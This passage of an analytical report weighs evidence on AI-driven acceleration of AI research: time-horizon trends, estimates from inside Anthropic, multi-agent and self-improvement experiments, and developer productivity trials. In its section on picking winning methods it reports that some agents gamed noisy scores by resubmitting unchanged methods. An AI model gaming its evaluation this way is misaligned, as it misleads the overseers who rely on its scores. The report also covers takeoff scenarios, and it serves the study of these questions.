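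A second series is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

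METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that the public data points also fit a different explanation, a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models together with growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

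### Other reasons for a shorter doubling time

Under the first table's assumptions, a doubling time of 110 days would imply that AI had multiplied research labour by between six and seven if nothing else had changed, but much else has changed.

Changing the test tasks alone can change the estimated growth rate. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although it tested mostly the same models. METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set and estimated the times for the rest.

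The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, at an hour. Models crossed the easy range in those two years, which probably explains some of the apparent speed-up. It can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 27 hours, which is entirely above that range.

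New training methods are another cause of the recent pace of progress. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Suppose a company raises the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent in two years. This change multiplies its reinforcement learning compute by 50, on top of the growth in its total compute. The company can't repeat that increase, because the share can't exceed 100 percent. Some of the recent pace may therefore be temporary.

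Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length before answering. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that using extra computing power per task in this way has probably sped up general AI progress. Some recent models keep improving when they get more computing power per task than they ever used in training, so a longer horizon may partly reflect testers giving models more computing power.

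Developers have aimed their training at the kind of task that METR uses. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any change hard to detect.

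Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with records of research work at OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, benchmark time horizons exaggerate how quickly AI is getting better at the work that a takeoff depends on.

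Companies have also bought more computing power for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computers, and that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The calculation uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI quadruples the labour and the company quadruples its research computing to match, progress becomes four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast.

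The distinction between the effect of AI and the effect of more computers matters for a hard takeoff, because a company can copy AI researchers much faster than it can get more chips. It matters even if AI arguably caused the whole change, since the company bought the computers because of AI.

### Algorithms and computing power

How much AI researchers should affect a trend depends on how much of past progress came from research. Outsiders have had to guess, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier,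 and public estimates have typically been too high.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that "most" is consistent with the largest models having used more. The report also covers only one company.

The share of progress that comes from algorithms affects what we should infer from the curves. If algorithms contribute 80 percent instead of half, nine times as much research labour would bring the doubling time down to 75 days instead of 98, and a hundred times as much would bring it down to 24 days instead of 36. AI researchers would have more effect on total progress because less of it would depend on building chip factories. A doubling time of 110 days would also imply only about four times as much labour, so the recent speed-up would be weaker evidence that AI is already doing much of the research.

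Kaplan's report therefore supports the difference argument's fourth premise on one point, since a shortage of chips for ever larger training runs would hold progress back less than many people assumed. But experiments still need chips, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Algorithmic progress also includes several kinds of work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the best public methods and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they improved efficiency about 44-fold, which is nearly a doubling every year. The models were tiny by current standards and were tested on fairly easy questions, so the proportions may differ for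 frontier models. But finding, filtering and buying data is different work from inventing an architecture, and AI may not speed up both equally.

We also can't always separate the effects of algorithms and computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that saves only 10 percent in a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. Someone who measures the technique at the larger scale will credit the whole gain to algorithms, although most of it would vanish without the bigger computers. Davidson thinks the error is small if companies remeasure every few months, because their training runs don't grow much in that time, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

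Kaplan's article is mainly about another series, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic and OpenAI have now published their loss series, and both fall over time. Loss doesn't depend on which tasks a tester chooses, so it avoids some of the problems with time horizons. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, so it would miss a speed-up there.

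### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts has looked for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress, in the history of technology. It measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the past rate. Computer chess, for example, had a jump of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones.

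AI Impacts left out measures that start from zero. Making the first Xootr scooter, for example, raised the number in the world from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is uninteresting. AI Impacts argues that even if AI similarly starts high on some important new measure, anything important enough to transform the economy would also show up in an older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

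The search for cases was unfinished, so the verified ones are a poor basis for a percentage. A count that started from a sample of 50 technologies suggested that jumps are more common. The rate depends heavily on which technologies and measures people choose, and on how large an advance must be to count.

Ten years of progress is also a high threshold for a large jump in a field that moves as fast as AI. At METR's long-run pace, the time horizon doubles more than 18 times in ten years, so a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 400,000. A two-year jump would multiply it by 13, enough to turn a day's work into nearly two weeks', but wouldn't count as large. We can therefore infer little about how often to expect two-year jumps from the rarity of ten-year ones.

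Recent steps in AI have been much smaller than either. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* discusses one of the larger steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. That increase would take about eight months at the long-run pace, so Claude Opus 4.6 arrived five to six months early. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump.

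This record counts against sudden emergence, but much less against an explosive aftermath.

### Whether a slightly worse system comes first

Christiano gives a reason to expect jumps to stay small. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. Even an AI that is mediocre at research is valuable, so competing companies will use it. By the time the excellent one arrives, people will already have seen its predecessors speed up progress.

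Yudkowsky replied that economic output can keep growing smoothly until late in AI development, because regulations and slow adoption by customers may keep weaker systems from having much effect on it. He also argued that a smooth increase in an underlying quantity can have abrupt consequences. For example, hominid brains grew over millions of years, but only one species went to the Moon.

The Chicago reactor helps show how both can be right. If each neutron produces on average *k* new ones, and *k* is below 1, a steady outside source keeps the number of neutrons at 1/(1 − *k*) times what it would be without the reaction. That is 10 times as many when *k* is 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. When *k* is above 1, the number grows even without the outside source. Someone measuring the reactor's heat would have noticed almost nothing until the end. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons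 as they added each layer of uranium and graphite, and could predict which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining.

World output is like a reactor's heat, since most of the economy has little to do with AI research and reacts slowly to it. Time horizons are closer to the neutron count, and their growth sped up before AI could do all of the research, as Christiano would expect. The nearest equivalent to *k* would be how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which depends partly on the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish that share.

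The weak point in Christiano's argument is that it needs the slightly worse system to be in use for long enough to matter. If a company's AI goes from a mediocre researcher to an excellent one in two months, the mediocre version still comes first, but it gives outsiders very little warning.

### How late a trend would show a takeoff

A change of pace becomes detectable in trend data once its effect has grown larger than the measurement error. METR's revised estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, about a factor of two either way. If the doubling time suddenly fell from 196 days to 98, it would take 196 days for a model's horizon to reach twice what the old trend predicted. Data from several models would reveal the change sooner, but probably not within the first two or three months.

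A sharper acceleration would exceed the measurement error within days, but testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. With a doubling time of four days, capabilities would double two to four times during the tests. METR's published series covers public models, but companies also have stronger unreleased ones. Tasks also become useless as models outgrow them. METR warned in May 2026 that its revised task set couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

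Even reviewers with inside access publish their findings after a delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out sixteen weeks after 15 July, long enough for time horizons to double at the latest pace.

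Forecasting is harder than detection. Suppose the doubling time is now 110 days, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 20 percent more.

| Time from now | Growth if doublings get shorter | Growth if they stay the same | Growth if they get longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | About 3.5-fold | About 3-fold | About 3-fold |
| One year | 30-fold | 10-fold | 7-fold |

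After six months, the three cases differ by less than the error in a single measurement. After 18 months, the first has become infinite, while the third has grown only about 14-fold. Forecasters can therefore extend the trend with some confidence for a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* forecast a best time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November, though on different tasks. A two-year forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

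Cotra shows how much that assumption matters, since a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, by Amdahl's law, a bottleneck may barely show in the progress curve until the rest of the work has become much faster.

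AI trends have an advantage over older growth data. No amount of historical data could distinguish the invented worlds Desk and Bench, but their curves would diverge as soon as AI had doubled the speed of thought, and people could then tell which world they lived in. To draw the same inference about AI research, people would need to measure, independently of the curve, how much faster thinking had become.

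## Experiments on AI systems

Researchers can vary one property at a time in an AI agent, a model that works through a task using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For example, they can give the same task to one agent or to nine copies, allow more reasoning time, or switch to a better model.

These experiments bear on Yudkowsky's ranking, in which extra minds help least, faster or larger ones help more, and better-designed ones help most.

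### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use copies of an AI is to have them all try the same problem. If the AI solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 100 copies will succeed. Another 100 copies raise that to 98 percent, so most of the gain comes from the first 100. The gain is smaller with real copies because they share the original's weaknesses.

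Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. A computer can do this for a formal proof, but many other attempts are judged by scores that depend partly on luck. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour such as deception out of small language models. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and they warn that choosing the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that involved cheating.

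### Teams that share a fixed budget

Copies can also divide a task among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three, a lead agent directed the work, the agents debated one another, or both. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had only a share.

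| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Best team, compared with a single agent | Worst team, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 percent | 81 percent better | 57 percent better |
| Web research | 31.8 percent | 9 percent better | 35 percent worse |
| Office work | 62.9 percent | 6 percent better | 11 percent worse |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 percent | 2 percent better | 19 percent worse |
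| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 percent | 2 percent worse | 15 percent worse |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 percent | 39 percent worse | 70 percent worse |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies the company's operations. The Minecraft tasks can't be divided this way, because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, and used much of its budget on messages. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average than single agents.

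Adding agents soon stopped helping. In tests with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Debating teams that used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The number of exchanges also grew faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for a single agent to 26–44 for small teams that communicated. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 exchanges, and conclude that a fixed budget is spread too thinly across more than three or four agents.

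They also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the support for it is mixed. In two of the six sets of tasks, the rule held for 94 percent of the combinations of model and task. But the threshold comes from an interaction in their statistical model between single-agent performance and the number of agents, and they downgraded that interaction to a tentative pattern after accounting for having only six sets. Office work is also an exception, since the best team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63 percent of the time.

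These results are only indirect evidence about copying. The average budget was 4,800 tokens per attempt, while GPT-5 typically needs at least 100,000 for a software task that takes a person an hour. More importantly, the experiment divided a fixed amount of computing power among more agents. A company that copies an AI researcher would normally give each copy its own hardware, so the useful comparison is between one fully equipped agent and a thousand of them. Very large teams can achieve a lot under those conditions. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together* that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

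### How teams go wrong

*Worse Together* is mainly about agents that work for different people. In each of its 77 scenarios, several people wanted something from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or the calendar of a fully booked clinic. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that acted for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. When the people in the scenario were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the single agent.

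With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active members on average (about 1.6, compared with 2.6).

Messages also arrived too late. In a set of scenarios about group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was sent the request or already had it in 94 to 99 percent of cases, but could see it when placing the order in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that agents had to read their messages before ordering, and Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without the rule. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81 percent) than with them (70 percent).

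Copies doing research for one company would share an employer, but agents with a shared goal can still neglect part of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for two weaker models.

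Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. The programmers were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across models from 24 percentage points to 4. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

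The experiment measures priorities more than productivity, because a program that misses more patients costs less to run. The effect also depends on the task. When the agents built a news recommender instead, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well.

Identical agents may also make the same choice when they would do better to split up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* reports a 2026 experiment on groups of nine agents. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose one resource and at least two chose the other. In some groups, every agent saw the same random number in its instructions, and in others, each agent saw a different one. For one model, using different numbers barely changed the total demand for each resource,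 but agents in the same group made a mix of choices, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

Mixing different models is a more expensive way to get variety, and Kim and colleagues found little benefit in a small test. Teams with a lead agent did 12.6 percentage points worse when they mixed strong and weak models than when they used only the strong one, while debating teams did 2 points better. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies attribute the limits on larger teams to redundant work, limited diversity and coordination overhead.

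Better organisation fixed many of these failures. Three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. With a leader told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent at sharing a computing budget, but teams of sixteen did not. These results suggest that the problem is often poor management rather than a fixed limit on what copies can do together. But each environment needed its own fix, and we can learn little from experiments with nine or sixteen agents about how to manage millions.

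### Longer thinking and better models

A company can divide a budget among several agents or spend it on letting one agent work for longer. Kim and colleagues' experiment allows a comparison of the two at equal cost. Single agents succeeded at 46.6 percent of tasks on average, and teams whose members worked separately succeeded at 37 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to parallel work, because the program that combined the answers didn't take a majority vote or pick the best one. Even so, the separate agents did much better than the single agent at financial analysis. Longer sequential work seems to be better when each step depends on the last, as Amdahl's law would suggest, but not for every kind of task.

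*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the value of extra thinking in AI research. An AI chose experiments for eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model, and interpreted the results. A separate AI wrote the code and was the same in every attempt. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours and last up to 120 hours in total, with no other limit on the AI's thinking. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the AI needed, so an AI that needs half the time has a multiplier of 2.

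When Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while it waited for results, its multiplier became 1.38 times as high, though the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53 percent. At the recent pace of progress, developers would get the same gain from better models in about six weeks.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5.0 with the extra thinking, and cost less to run. Better models also made more use of the time they had. GPT-5 improved its result after the first 30 hours of chip time in 21 percent of attempts, compared with 43 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often found one solution that worked and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings. Giving such a model ten times as long would probably not have made it a good researcher.

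This supports the top of Yudkowsky's ranking, since better models improved results more than extra thinking or extra agents did. But the comparison leaves out the cost of developing the better model, which is far more than the cost of a few extra hours of thinking. The evidence on whether speed matters more than the number of agents is weaker. Letting an AI think for longer isn't the same as making it faster, because a faster AI would have the same thoughts in less time. None of these experiments tested speed directly, which would require running the same model at different speeds and measuring how soon it finished each project.

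### AI that improves AI

Experiments on self-modification differ in what they allow the AI to change. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to suggest changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made a calculation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law implies that the calculation had taken up only about 5 percent of that time. Halving the training time would take 69 successive improvements of 1 percent each.

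The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffolding. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks some to modify, and tests the results on programming tasks. Its success rate at fixing real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 percent. However, the weights of the underlying language model never changed, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as a more precise way to edit files.

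In 2026, Chen and colleagues let AI agents change how other models were trained. In most of their experiments, the agents trained much smaller models. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet had most of its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on a test of its behaviour to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released.

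| System | What it changed | Measured result | Would the gain help the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code used to train Gemini | 1 percent less training time | Slightly |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffolding | From 20 to 50 percent of bugs fixed | Yes, within the limits of its fixed model |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Training data for another model | 65 percent on a behaviour test | Nobody measured this |

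None of these systems is close to a self-sustaining loop. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent gain does feed back, because faster training helps Google build the next Gemini, but it is too small to change the pace much. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that an AI can usefully change the training of a model slightly stronger than itself. But the change improved the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and a better-behaved model isn't necessarily better at training its successor.

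### Choosing experiments

The compute multiplier is relevant to growth models because an AI that learns more from each experiment could ease a shortage of computing power. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, at 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a series of experiments that would take an expert a year would take about five months on the same hardware. Each of the model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

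A multiplier of 2 is not equivalent to twice as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer series of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from the results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. They measured savings only for experiments run one after another, but leading AI companies run many side by side.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because results usually improve quickly at the start of a project and slowly towards the end, so a small gain in quality can save many hours. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours improving a result by 5 percent, an AI whose results are 5 percent better throughout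 matches the expert's final result after about 20 hours.

The faster trend matters more if progress consists of many small improvements and getting each one sooner lets the next begin. The slower trend is a better guide if progress depends on results that experts can't reach at all. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill is growing as fast at the largest companies as it is on problems that fit on one chip.

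The AIs also had weaknesses that don't show up in a single score. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake chance variation for a real improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature. Many of the best combined or modified known methods, but none contained a new component. This means that the rapid trend comes from skilful use of existing ideas. It doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people, because the human experts invented nothing in their chosen solutions either, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for an invention.

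### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues tested a larger part of the research process. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code and tried the methods on a small model, training it for about half an hour each time. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over in all ten cases.

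For seven of the behaviours, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents, because the people got one attempt each and couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the team of agents got about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents' advantage may come less from better ideas than from fast feedback and cheap labour. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

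A second comparison avoids part of this problem. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Human guidance therefore seems to add little on problems of this kind, though all the agents had read the published work of human researchers.

This experiment also gives some evidence on how copies can cooperate. In tests on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, agents that could read each other's results closed 23 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 17 percent for agents that couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. Sharing didn't make the agents' proposals more varied, and on sycophancy 98 percent of them used the same basic method.

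### Research that is hard to score

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI or its evaluator could get a score within minutes or hours. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose solutions could be scored quickly and reliably, typically in less than ten minutes. Researchers often have to work out what to measure first. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

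With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so we can't tell how much of their own advantage they would have lost. The two models lost similar proportions, which suggests that AI may be improving at about the same rate on less clearly defined problems, but from a lower starting point.

Some research decisions, such as which projects to fund, must be made before anyone can score the results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. Most models did little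 better than chance, including some of the best at other tasks.

The human figure depends on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept only preferences that researchers held strongly after discussing them, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether their preferences were right. Because there were few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that AI doesn't yet share expert taste in safety research, but weak evidence about how far behind it is.

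In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read the literature in a research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers judged these against the papers that people published in the same area in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people would pursue, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals were furthest behind the human work on chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the agents probably weren't finding good opportunities that people had missed.

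The comparison puts AI at a disadvantage, because the human ideas had already survived long enough to become papers. But it suggests a limit on what copying can achieve. Writing 90,000 proposals takes little computing power, but testing them all may take a lot, and an AI that can't tell which are promising will waste much of that power on bad ones.

A company could try to train AI to judge research better, but the training signal would be slow and sparse. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in alignment. Some kinds of bad behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and nobody has written tests for the kinds still unknown. They worry that capabilities will improve faster than alignment because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

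## AI at work in research, and expert forecasts

Staff at AI companies now use AI on long projects that involve code review, arguments about priorities and waiting for training runs. This gives the companies evidence that experiments on small, quickly scored problems can't provide. But these projects aren't controlled experiments, and the companies decide what to publish.

### Code and output at Anthropic

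Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March it also polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company finds this estimate plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat smaller.

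Outsiders were more sceptical. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and 1.6-fold a little later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for a third party to survey the staff instead. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier, smaller Anthropic survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

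### Trials with developers

METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In a trial between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

That result concerns the AI of early 2025. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

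| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while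 they waited.

The missing tasks matter because the gains were uneven. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25 percent for the developer who seemed to gain most. All of these are far below fourfold, but models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so the trials are now better evidence of how badly people judge their own productivity than of what current AI can do.

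### From more code to faster progress

Even an accurate measurement of coding speed wouldn't show how much faster research goes, partly because people change what they work on. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

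The value figures may be too high as well. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. METR could look at published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

An example from Anthropic raises the same problem. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had put the work off, presumably because it didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of research labour would therefore exaggerate their value.

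METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated how much writing eight times as much code might raise a researcher's output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This answer hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If the two are strong complements, researchers spend less time coding and much more on everything else as AI speeds up coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and AI need only have made it about four times as fast. In both cases, output rises between 2.75-fold and 3.1-fold.

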